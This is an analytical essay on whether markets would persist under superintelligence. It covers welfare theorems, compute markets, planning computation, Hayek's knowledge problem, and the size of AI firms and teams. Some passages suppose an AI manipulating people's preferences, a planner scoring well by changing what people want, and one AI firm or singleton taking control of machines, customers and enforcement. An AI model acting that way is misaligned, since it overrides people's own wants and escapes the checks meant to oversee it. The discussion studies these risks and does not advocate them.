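If the second welfare theorem held in a world with superintelligence, society could let markets run and use transfers to correct the distribution. In *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), Perrier argues that the theorem would need much more than the classical conditions to hold there. Perrier calls an economy superintelligent if at least one AI in it is far more capable than the institutions meant to check and respond to it.

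Perrier derives seven conditions, one of which is a version of convexity. Institutions must settle which AIs count as having welfare, and must govern or price any copying, merging or self-modification that would affect the result. If an AI's choices reveal different preferences in different settings, a stable rule must determine which ones count. The law must directly protect any right whose loss no payment could compensate for. No one may reshape another party's preferences between the transfer and the trade. Finally, institutions must be able to detect when the outcome is not the one they intended.

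The two owners illustrate the condition about reshaping preferences. Suppose an AI acting for the computing owner persuades the probe owner that probes are worth only 12√y. With 50 units each, the owners now have no reason to trade. The price still works as it should, and the outcome is efficient under the new preferences, but it loses 2 units of value under the old ones.

Perrier's theorem is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The classical theorem gives conditions that are sufficient for prices and transfers to work. Perrier proves only that the seven conditions are necessary, so a society that met all seven would still have no guarantee that prices and transfers would work. The proof also covers only the standard way of constructing the prices. Some of the conditions are nearly true by definition. For example, Perrier requires an outcome that institutions can certify, so the condition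 that they be able to verify it adds little. The idea that advanced AIs would have shifting preferences is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't estimate how often any condition would fail.

The paper is still useful as a list of ways "let markets run and redistribute" could go wrong. Manipulation seems the most serious, because it requires only a very persuasive AI and doesn't depend on whether AIs have welfare. A single planner wouldn't necessarily remove this danger, because a planner that aims to give people what they want could score well by changing what they want.

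### Markets inside one organisation

People have run markets under a single owner for decades, often to share computers. *A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes an auction in which the price of computer time moved with demand. Users bid on paper for blocks of time, using tokens allotted by priority, so more important projects got better access. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and a user who lost could look for a cheaper block at a less popular hour. The market needed prices because its users had differing interests. Each wanted their own work done first, and if requests had cost no tokens, everyone could have called their work urgent. Those in charge still decided the allotment of tokens, which played the same role as the starting shares of energy.

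Twenty years later, Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed that programs should buy and sell processor time and storage. They called such systems agoric, after the Greek word for a marketplace. A program might have to decide whether to store a result or recompute it for each request. It should store the result if the rent for the memory is less than the cost of recomputing it multiplied by the rate of requests. When memory becomes scarce, the rent rises, and programs across the system delete their least valuable stored results without any central instruction. *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller 1988) worked out the details of auctions for processor time and rents for storage.

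If one person owns the machine and all the programs, the currency in an agoric system only circulates among that person's own programs. Miller and Drexler thought that it could still provide information that helps to coordinate the work. Such a system has prices only because the calculation is divided among many programs. When the programs belong to different people, those people have different interests, and the payments matter to them. Miller and Drexler did not recommend prices for everything and expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", since for small enough transactions the bookkeeping would use more resources than it saved.

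A few such markets went into operation. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) sold idle time on a network of workstations, with currency as a form of priority. But *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues) observed that the idea kept returning without catching on in practice. Markets also take work to run, even when nobody is trying to make a profit. In *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (2007) ran auctions on two shared research systems and found that some users could not or would not accept the uncertainty of bidding, so they added an option to buy immediately at a higher price. They also taxed savings as part of managing the currency.

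*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an auction Google tried, in which its engineering teams used budget dollars to trade processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters of machines. Each team entered the combinations it would accept and the most it would pay. Software then raised the price of whatever was in excess demand and recalculated what every bidder would want, repeating this until no shortages remained. This is the same search that takes the price of energy from 0.8 to 1, but with about 100 bidders and 100 resources, and it took a few minutes on a computer.

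Over six experimental auctions at Google, prices rose in crowded clusters, and several large teams sold their space there and moved somewhere cheaper. Other teams paid a large premium to stay. Their choices depended on how much work it would take to rewrite their software to run elsewhere, which the teams understood better than the company did. Stokely and colleagues reported that Google used its machines better overall, though the results were preliminary. They also acknowledged that their procedure finds an allocation without shortages but not necessarily the best one. In unusual cases where participants both buy and sell, it may never settle.

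Google's market needed prices for both reasons. The teams had their own interests, and the company wanted to discourage them from hoarding machines and overestimating their needs. If every team had cared only about what was best for Google, the company would not have had that problem or needed budgets. But knowledge of what each move would cost would still have been spread across about a hundred teams, and announcing a price would still have been an easy way to use it. A superintelligence whose many parts shared one goal would be in the same position whenever those parts held information that was hard to send to the centre.

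## Could a superintelligence plan everything without markets?

Kantorovich's plywood factory had eight machines, and Google's auction had about 100 bidders. A whole economy has millions of goods and billions of people, and economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could plan on that scale. Their dispute, the socialist calculation debate, mixed several separate problems. A planner has to know what things are worth, work out the plan, gather knowledge scattered among many people, and get honest reports from people who may gain by lying. Intelligence helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

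### Valuing things without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), which considers a state that owns every factory, mine and machine, while its citizens still buy and sell consumer goods. Since nobody buys or sells machines, they have no prices, and Mises thought planners therefore could not tell which way of making something was cheapest. In a later passage, available on Econlib, he asked how a socialist director could know whether a hydroelectric station was the most economical source of energy. Prices left over from capitalism would help at first, but the prices of 1900 would be little use to a director in 1949.

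Suppose a dam takes 300 tonnes of concrete and 100 of steel, and a solar farm with the same output takes 100 of concrete and 200 of steel. The dam is cheaper only if a tonne of steel is worth more than two tonnes of concrete. Engineers can't settle this by studying dams, because the relative value of steel and concrete depends on everything else people could do with them.

A market values resources through prices. Mises was right that a planner also needs valuations, but he was wrong that only exchange can supply them. Two decades later, Kantorovich showed that a planner can derive shadow prices from its goal and the available techniques, without any sale.

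The planner still needs a goal. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) examines whether Kantorovich's method could have run the Soviet economy. Shalizi points out that any plan starts from relative weights, so someone has to decide how many towels are worth giving up for one more bedsheet. Kantorovich let officials fix the proportions of goods in advance, but they still had to choose those proportions. Shalizi doubts that any human planner, dictator or electorate could form real preferences about millions of goods in every town.

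The AI that computes pi avoids this problem because it can value everything by how many extra digits that thing makes possible. A planner that serves humanity has to weigh one person's wants against another's, and people disagree about how to do that. More intelligence would help the planner predict what each set of weights leads to, but wouldn't settle whose wants should count for more.

### Could anyone compute the plan?

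In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises with a procedure much like Google's auction. A planning board would announce prices for production goods and adjust them until nothing ran short or piled up. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange called this kind of trial and error old-fashioned and wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

Shalizi checked whether it could. For a linear program with n variables and m constraints, he gives the number of steps that the best general methods of the time might need as proportional to

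(m + n)^1.5 · n² · log(1/ε)

where ε is the error the planner will accept. If m is about as large as n, the count grows roughly as n^3.5. A thousand times as many variables then take about 30 billion times as many steps. Accepting a rougher answer saves little, because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. With n at 12 million, n^3.5 is about 6 × 10^24. An Nvidia H100 chip does up to about 7 × 10^13 high-precision operations a second, so a million of them could do that many operations in about a day. If there are as many constraints as products and the planner wants an error of one part in a million, the factors left out of n^3.5 multiply the count by about 40, and the job takes about 40 days. AI companies already use a similar number of operations to train a single large model.

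But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations, the plan has 12 billion variables. Shalizi noted that good software could solve a problem with 12 million variables on a desktop computer in a few minutes. To be generous, he assumed one second, then multiplied by 30 billion to account for the larger number of variables, and got about a thousand years.

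His arithmetic is right, but the desktop figure doesn't fit the general formula. A desktop computer of 2012 did perhaps 10^11 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^13 in five minutes, far fewer than 6 × 10^24. The formula covers the worst case, in which every variable may affect every other, but in real problems most of those connections are missing. A ball-bearing plant needs steel and electricity but no brown shoes, and the software saves time by skipping the missing connections.

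| | 12 million variables | 12 billion variables |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the worst case (n^3.5) | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^35 |
| Time on a million H100 chips | 1 day | 90 million years |
| Steps, scaled up from five minutes on a desktop | 3 × 10^13 | 10^24 |
| Time on a million H100 chips | far less than a second | 4 hours |

The four-hour estimate assumes that the chips run at full speed, which they rarely do on this kind of work. At 1% of full speed, the job would take a little over two weeks. Shalizi estimated that computers would have to double in speed 35 times to handle his thousand-year plan, which he expected to take half a century. A million H100s already provide about 29 of those doublings, because companies have put so many chips to work at once. His figures therefore no longer rule out such a plan, if real economies have as many missing connections as the problems the software handled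 in 2012.

He also considered a factor of a million instead of a thousand, to allow for more places and for goods needed at particular times. This gives 12 trillion variables and a worst case of about 6 × 10^45 steps. A computer running on the Sun's whole output, at the efficiency ceiling of 10^46 operations a second, could take that many steps in under a second.

Algorithms have also improved. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song showed how to solve a linear program in roughly the time needed to multiply two matrices of the same size, which was then about n^2.37 steps. In November 2026 Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI had proved that month that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For 12 million variables, this could reduce the worst-case count by a factor of about 7 at most. It makes no practical difference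 to a planner, because such multiplication methods have so far been faster only for matrices too large for any computer to store, and planning software gains much more by skipping blank entries.

Finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan, so a planner wouldn't make the calculation easier by announcing prices instead of quantities, as Lange proposed. The two problems have nearly the same mathematics. Shalizi mentions that the economist Samuel Bowles found it easy to repackage his Harvard microeconomics course as "The Theory of Economic Planning" for the University of Havana.

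### Problems that stay hard

Large indivisible projects, such as the telescope that is worthless until complete, make a plan much harder to compute. A planner that must accept or reject each of 300 such projects has about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations to choose from, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

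If they are right, a superintelligence can't always find the best plan either. But markets don't search all the combinations, so a planner could do better than a market without finding the best plan. Ordinary software already finds good answers to many large problems of this type without proving that they are the best.

Uncertainty also makes the problem larger. If ten independent events may or may not happen next year, the planner faces 1,024 possible years. Planning separately for each would raise the number of variables from 12 million to about 12 billion. With 30 such events, there are about a billion possible years. Real planners avoid this by preparing for the most likely cases and revising the plan when something happens. Firms in a market do the same, since nobody sells insurance against every combination of events.

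Other agents are harder to predict than the weather if they are as complex as the planner. The planner would need ten times its own computing power to simulate ten of them step by step. Shortcuts might help, but an agent that gains by being unpredictable can defeat them. Suppose a rival plans to raid one of two depots and the planner can guard only one. Either would win if it could foresee the other's choice, so each does best to choose at random. The planner then guards the right depot half the time. This problem would arise only if the planner had rivals, since copies that share its goal could report what they were about to do.

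A lone planner still could not predict its own discoveries. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow, because predicting a discovery in full would mean already having made it. Any plan that depends on new knowledge must therefore leave room for experiments and changes of course.

### Scattered and unspoken knowledge

Friedrich Hayek moved the debate from calculation to knowledge in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). A planner with all the relevant facts would only have to calculate, but Hayek thought no single mind could ever have them. A shipper knows which vehicles are half empty today, and a machinist has skills that are hard to put into words. Much of this knowledge would be out of date before anyone could report it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) therefore reads Hayek's argument as deeper than a claim that planning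 is inefficient in practice.

Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) retells Hayek's example of tin. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and people use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has invented a new use for it. Acemoglu adds that Hayek thought markets produce new information as well as process what people already know.

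This argument doesn't depend on computers being slow. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper that favours planning, treats computation as a solved problem but grants that a planner might still not know what to compute. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek for the view that central planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge, not a lack of intelligence. The blogger DBx (2026) quoted the company with approval and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

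Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) take the opposite view in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can own and copy, and lets the headquarters handle far more data at once. Walmart's head office, for example, can now see from sales data what only a local shopkeeper once knew.

Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning the neighbourhood's tastes. A manager who owns her café has a fallback if talks with the chain break down, so more of the reward for her effort is safe. If the headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes effort in each one more valuable. As long as only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the model favours her owning the café. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to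 produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get without the headquarters. The condition comes from comparing what a manager gains and loses in bargaining. Central ownership adds (λ − 1)/6 to her incentive through better coordination and subtracts α/2 by removing her fallback. λ must therefore exceed 2.5 if she could keep half the value alone, but only 1.3 if she could keep a tenth.

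A version with many managers limits how many cafés the headquarters can handle. With 100 cafés and α at a tenth, λ must exceed about 2.2 for the centre to do better if the headquarters can handle 50 cafés, but only 1.1 if it can handle all 100. Better AI raises this capacity and so favours the centre.

In this model, managers need ownership because they have interests of their own. The parts of a superintelligence that shared one goal wouldn't need a fallback to make them work hard. If information could also move freely among them, there would be no reason in the model to divide control.

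The evidence for centralisation so far comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Information technology is only one possible cause of that rise. These companies also still buy from suppliers and sell to customers at market prices, so their growth is evidence of more planning within a market, but doesn't show that an economy could work without one.

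Other economists doubt that AI necessarily favours centralisation. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published response to the paper, observes that headquarters hold much unspoken knowledge. A café owner with good AI could forecast demand herself and leave the chain. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI will improve planning inside firms and governments, but argues that prediction is different from discovery, because people learn some things only by trying them in competition with others.

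Goldfarb's objection holds only if there are owners who want to leave. Zou's point about discovery would also apply to a single planner, but the planner could run competing experiments itself. It could build two kinds of reactor, compare them and abandon the worse one, without anyone owning either. People in a market also try ideas that a central office would dismiss. A planner whose copies all thought alike might lose that advantage unless it deliberately made some of them think differently.

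Planning and markets are hard to compare fairly. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulated economies with 150 sectors and scored each system by its losses, such as unmet needs and inequality. The planner's average loss in the ten main runs was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for a simple market and 0.27 for an improved one. But the planner could use the table of which industries supply which others, while the market's firms could not. In a typical run, about 41% of sectors also had no firm assigned. Fernández Salguero concludes that the simulation does not establish that planning is better.

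### Asking people what they want

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that a superintelligence would still need prices because of incentives. Quila took this to mean that people's wants have to be revealed somehow, and suggested ways to learn them without trade. The superintelligence could send copies of itself to talk to everyone. People could enter requests into a computer at any time, or express them in whatever medium they liked. The superintelligence could also scan the mind of anyone who consented. Quila added that the information wouldn't have to travel through a chain of producers if general-purpose factories could make anything on the spot.

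Talking to everyone would be feasible. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 chip does at the lower precision AI uses. Holding eight billion conversations, each using that much computing, would need about 470 times the world's present AI computing capacity, or about nine doublings. The copies could also learn more than a shop learns from setting a price, because they could ask people why they hesitate as well as whether they will pay.

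But people don't always know what they want until they have it. Shalizi stresses that even a perfectly executed plan can disappoint the people who chose it, so a planner needs continuous feedback. In 2012 he thought nobody had proposed a feedback system as rich and easy to use as the market. Quila's running requests would be such a system if a superintelligence existed to answer them. For example, someone who hated their new house could say so that evening and have another by morning.

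Requests work less well for things that stay scarce. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AGI might remove the computational limit on planning and let societies allocate resources by need instead of price. But if need decides who gets the only original house by the lake, everyone who wants it has a reason to claim great need.

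Economists have designed rules that reward honesty in such cases. Suppose three people value the house at 10, 7 and 4 in terms of other goods. The planner gives it to the person with the highest claim and charges them the second-highest claim. If everyone is honest, the winner pays 7 and gains 3. If the second person falsely claims 12, they win but pay 10 for something worth 7 to them. Nobody gains by lying alone, but the first two people can gain by working together. If the second claims only 4, the price falls to 4 and they can share the saving.

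This rule requires some currency for payments, so it brings back a kind of price even under a perfectly benevolent planner. Without payments, the problem of misreporting is more general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, if people may have any preferences and at least three outcomes are possible, every fixed rule for choosing an outcome from their reported rankings either lets someone gain by misreporting or makes one person a dictator. The theorem covers rules that involve no randomness, and it applies however clever the planner is.

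This limit applies only if the planner must rely on people's reports of what they want. A superintelligence that could see through ordinary lies, or read wants directly from a brain, would avoid it. That might be enough if everyone else had only human abilities, but the planner could lose its advantage if each person had a superintelligent adviser helping to mislead it.

It would be hard to keep consent to the scans voluntary. People with honest claims would have little to lose by agreeing, so refusing would start to look suspicious. More people would then agree to avoid suspicion, until only those with something to hide or a strong attachment to privacy still refused. To keep consent voluntary, a planner would have to ignore refusals when it divided up the scarce goods, and some people would take advantage of that.

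The planner might also manipulate people, for example by persuading everyone who misses out on the lake house that they prefer the mountains. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, a set of working notes, suggests that the distinction between a person's own unspoken preferences and those an algorithm has constructed may then disappear. Markets offer weak protection, since advertisers also try to change what people want, but buyers can at least compare rival sellers. Whether people would be safe under a single planner depends on whether it cares about leaving their wants alone, because greater intelligence would make it better at both respecting and replacing them.

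### Decisions too far away to wait for

No amount of intelligence can make a signal travel faster than light. Light takes about an eighth of a second to go around the Earth, eight minutes to reach us from the Sun, and more than four years to reach the nearest star. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use Mars to show that even an economy run entirely by AI would have to leave some decisions to local machines. A signal between Earth and Mars takes roughly 4.3 to 21 minutes one way (they give this as the round trip), so an answer can take over 40 minutes.

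Even on Earth, signal delays would be long for a very fast mind. If an AI thought a million times faster than a person, the eighth of a second that a signal takes to circle the planet would feel like a day and a half. A colony at the nearest star would wait about eight and a half years for an answer from Earth. If its industry doubled every year, it would have grown about 360-fold by then, and the answer would be based on what the colony was like before that growth.

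Distant parts of a planner would therefore have to decide many things for themselves, but they wouldn't have to trade. Suppose a planner sends a probe to another star with a copy of its goal and everything it knows. The probe builds a fuel plant if it finds ice and moves on if it doesn't. The planner would have made the same choice with the same information, so it has no reason to pay the probe for choosing well. Energy might be plentiful at one star and scarce at another, so its shadow price would be very different at each. A copy could use those prices to decide which shipments would be worth the journey, but nobody would own the cargo or pay for it.

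Trade would become possible if the copies' goals drifted apart. After thousands of years of separate learning and repairs, a distant copy's goal might differ slightly from the planner's. The planner could try to prevent this by storing the goal in many places and correcting errors, as computers already do with data. If that failed, bargaining would be slow too, since an offer and its reply would together take more than eight years.

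### Objections that need someone else

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) turns arguments like those of Mises and Hayek into theorems. It limits its results to human policymakers and excludes anything like a deity. A superintelligence would fall somewhere between the two, and much depends on whether it has anyone else to deal with.

| Problem | One planner with its own goal | One planner that serves people | Several planners with different goals |
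|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Its goal sets the values | It must weigh people's wants against each other | Each values things differently |
| Computation | Some best plans may be out of reach | The same | Each must also predict the others |
| Knowledge | It needs sensors, local copies and experiments | It must also learn wants that change | Each can hide what it knows |
| Honest reports | Its parts have no reason to lie | People may lie about scarce goods | Rivals may lie whenever it pays |
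| Distance | Its parts must decide locally | The same | Bargaining is slow as well |

The difficulties in the first column limit how good a plan can be, but none of them requires buying and selling. So Quila was right that a capable enough planner with one goal could do without markets.

The second column is less favourable to quila. A benevolent planner could do without markets in most goods, because it could make more of whatever people asked for. For the few things it couldn't multiply, it might give everyone an equal budget of tokens and let them bid. The bids would show what people were willing to give up, so the planner wouldn't need to scan them or be suspicious of them. The planner would keep this market because it was useful, and could close it whenever it found something better.

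## Would AI systems work as one organisation or trade with each other?

Even if a superintelligence could plan everything without markets, separate AI systems might not adopt a single plan. They might keep trading because it took fewer resources than working as one organisation. Companies face this choice today. Employees usually move to another department because a manager told them to, not because a price changed. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why so much planning goes on inside companies if markets can coordinate production, and why one enormous firm doesn't produce everything if planning works.

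### Two costs that AI could lower

Coase explained why firms exist and what limits their size by comparing the costs of using a market with the costs of managing people. Buyers in a market have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each deal. Long contracts are also hard to write when buyers don't yet know exactly what they will need. An employer replaces many such deals with one agreement, under which the employee follows instructions within certain limits. But managing people takes work too, and as the firm grows, this becomes harder and managers make more mistakes. A firm therefore expands until managing one more piece of work costs as much as buying it from someone else.

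Suppose a company needs 100 jobs done. Managing the first job in-house costs $10, the second $20, the third $30 and so on, while finding and contracting an outside supplier costs $300 per job. The company does 30 jobs itself and outsources the other 70. AI could cut either or both of these costs to a tenth.

| | Cost of managing the nth job | Cost of buying a job | Jobs done in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
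| Before AI | $10 × n | $300 | 30 |
| AI lowers only the cost of buying | $10 × n | $30 | 3 |
| AI lowers only the cost of managing | $1 × n | $300 | 100 |
| AI lowers both | $1 × n | $30 | 30 |

If both costs fall in the same proportion, the company saves a lot of money but still does 30 jobs itself. Coase made this point about the telephone, which could make firms larger by helping managers direct distant staff, or smaller by making it easier to buy from other firms.

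In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) focus on the cost of buying. They expect AI agents to find suppliers, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very little cost. By Coase's rule, this alone would make firms smaller. But they leave out AI's effect on production costs, so they predict only that the line between making and buying could shift significantly. They also leave out superintelligence. They point out that markets can become congested when contacting others takes little effort. Many employers, for example, now receive several times as many job applications as before because applying is so easy.

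Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the management costs that limit the size of human firms seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly, and most would rather not work, so managers have to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to train them not to shirk. A firm could also copy whatever one AI worker learned to all the others, an advantage that grows with the firm's size. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, as management costs fall, many specialised firms can suddenly give way to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

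AI's effects on knowledge could favour either large organisations or trade between firms. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs note in *Transformative AI and Firms* that what an AI has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike an experienced lawyer's instinct for a difficult case, this knowledge can move easily between machines, which should make large organisations easier to run. But firms keep work in-house partly to protect their secrets. If AI could uncover competitors' secrets anyway, firms would have less reason to avoid outside suppliers.

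### Competence and coordination

To predict how large AI firms would become, we need to know how quickly they become harder to manage as they grow. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), models this using two abilities. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing. Coordination is skill at working with others, for example by communicating clearly and keeping to a shared goal. Competence determines how much a firm of a given size produces, and coordination determines how output per member changes as the firm grows.

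In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Firms need both skills, so the formula for competence heavily penalises a weakness in either. Six coders working together produce 5.0 units each, but three coders and three writers produce 13.8 each. The best firm size is six in both cases, because coders and writers are equally good at coordinating.

In a firm with m members, each member produces

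L · e^(φm/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(y* − 1)

Here L is the firm's competence and y* is its members' average coordination score. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The number φ sets the strength of this gain, and Imas and colleagues use φ = 7/4 for illustration. The last factor combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues. If y* is below 1, this factor shrinks as the firm grows.

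To find the best size, we can compare the two effects of adding members. The logarithm of the middle factor rises at a rate of φ/(1 + m)², and the logarithm of the last factor falls at a rate of (1 − y*)/(1 + m). Output per member is highest when these rates are equal, which happens at

m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

| Coordination score | Most productive size | Output per member if competence is 1 |
|---|---|---|
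| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.78 | 7 | 2.9 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.7 |
| 1 or more | no limit | keeps rising with size |

In the example, coders and writers score 0.75, and specialist coordinators, who are poor at both tasks, score 0.97. The average person scores about 0.78. At a score of exactly 1, output per member keeps rising towards a ceiling of about 5.75, and above 1 it has no ceiling.

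The formula for the best firm size doesn't include competence, so an AI a thousand times more competent than people, but only as good at coordinating as the average person, would still work best in firms of seven. Such a large gap between the two abilities is doubtful. A superintelligence would presumably also be better at explaining its work, dividing up a problem and noticing a colleague's mistake, so its coordination score would rise with its competence, but might still stay below 1.

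The model also takes the size of each AI as given. A developer might give each of a firm's seven copies more computing power instead of adding an eighth. The number of copies in a firm is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power is under one direction.

### When one firm takes the whole market

Imas and colleagues describe four regimes for AI and work out what happens in two markets. Buyers in the large market will take any amount at the same price, while buyers in the small one eventually have as much as they want.

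| Regime | Task skills | Coordination | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best person at every task | At least the human average, but below 1 | Many small firms, both AI and human | AI firms |
| Supercompetent AI | Above every person | No higher than 1 | AI firms of about seven copies, with human coordinators | Teams of human specialists |
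| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best person at every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm | Human firms and mixed firms |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above every person | Above every person, and above 1 | One giant AI firm | AI firms and human specialists |

The last row describes AI that has only just reached superintelligence by this definition, a far lower bar than quila's near-optimal agent.

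If the score is below 1, a growing market gets more firms, and each firm's share shrinks towards zero. If it is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per member, so its costs rise more slowly than its output. At a score of 1.1, for example, producing ten times as much costs about eight times as much. In a large enough market, one giant AI firm can therefore undercut all the others. In a small market, a firm runs out of customers before it gains much from its size, so several firms can survive. As coordination improves further, the giant firm may shrink, because fewer copies can make everything buyers want.

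The giant's advantage could be very small. Splitting its work between two equal firms would raise the total cost by about 6.5% at a score of 1.1, but by only 0.7% at 1.01. If the advantage is that small, any drawback of size that the model leaves out, such as signal delays between distant sites, could be enough to keep two firms in business.

Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over in practice. Their assumption that firms can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price is especially important for an economy with scarce resources. If energy or chips were scarce, a large firm that kept growing would push up the rent it paid, and its costs might stop falling.

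The model also has only one kind of AI, which every firm can rent on the same terms. If three companies each owned a different AI and refused to rent it to the others, we could not use the model to predict whether one of them would take the whole market. That company would need a better AI than the other two, or a way to buy them out.

Even a giant firm would not have to be a singleton. It would allocate resources internally by instruction, as quila's planner would, but it would still rent machines from their owners and sell its products to customers. In the model, it also can't charge a monopoly price, because another firm could enter and replace it. AI producers would mostly stop trading with each other in that market, but the firm's trade with machine owners and customers would still be an economy in the exchange sense. To become quila's singleton, the firm would also have to control the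 machines, the customers and whoever enforces its contracts.

### Would copies of one AI coordinate better than people?

People have limited attention, know things they can't put into words and have their own careers to think about. Imas and colleagues argue that copies of one AI need not have these problems. The copies have the same weights, so they represent ideas in the same way. A person handing over a project usually has to summarise it, but one copy can give another its complete working state, including its code, unfinished reasoning and all the text it was working from. The copies can also all pursue the same objective.

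But a copy that receives another copy's working state still has to process it. If 1,000 copies each write 10,000 words an hour and share everything, each has to read about 10 million words an hour. They would have to write summaries or decide who needs to read what, as people in large organisations do. Reading much faster may not solve this, because superintelligences could also write much faster.

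AIs with identical weights can also make identical mistakes. Suppose five checkers each judge 90% of cases correctly, and the majority decides. The majority is right 99.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 90% of the time if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies used in many firms could spread the same errors across the economy. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. To avoid this, developers could train a variety of AIs, but AIs with different weights might find it harder to exchange what they know.

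Copies of an AI system might not share an objective. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can't be sure what goal an AI has learned. Even if every copy learned the same goal, the copies might still compete. If each wants its own task to succeed, two copies with different tasks want different things, like two chess players who each want to win.

An organisation of copies with competing goals might need an internal market, like the one Google tried. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Haupt and colleagues in which AI systems cooperated better in training once they could make formal contracts with each other.

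### How well AI teams work today

Today's AI teams seem to be well below a coordination score of 1. Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41–87% for teams of AI agents on benchmark tasks, from work by Cemri and colleagues in 2025. But those figures include every kind of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in more than 200 runs, Cemri and colleagues traced about 42% of failures to how people had specified the system, 37% to misalignment between agents and 21% to poor checking of the results. A single agent can also fail because its instructions are ambiguous, so we can't tell how much working as a team reduced performance unless a single agent attempts the same tasks.

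Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks and gave every system the same total amount of reasoning, about 4,800 tokens per attempt on average. A team of four would have had about 1,200 tokens per member if they shared equally. Imas and colleagues report that, in this study, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. We would expect a team to do worst on this kind of work, because each step depends on the one before and little can be done in parallel. The result is weaker evidence about projects that divide easily into independent parts.

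Communication helped to contain mistakes. Teams whose members exchanged no messages amplified errors 17.2 times as much as a single agent did, compared with 4.4 to 7.8 times for the three designs in which agents communicated. But coordination took time, with hybrid teams needing about 44 turns of reasoning and response per task, more than six times as many as a single agent.

The most direct evidence on firm size comes from experiments in Ord (2026), which Imas and colleagues use to estimate how output grows with the number of agents. They put the exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much. With coordination scores that low, a team of two to four would be the most productive in the illustrative formula. Imas and colleagues also report that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.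 They add that this probably understates the economic value of teams, because it doesn't count the time saved. A team that finishes in a day what one agent would finish in a week may be worth the extra computing.

Newer and much larger teams of agents still have trouble coordinating. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that agents trained to work together often end up working independently instead of dividing the work. OpenAI had been running thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems. According to Imas and colleagues, Brown credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier and attributed the rest to what single agents can do over long tasks.

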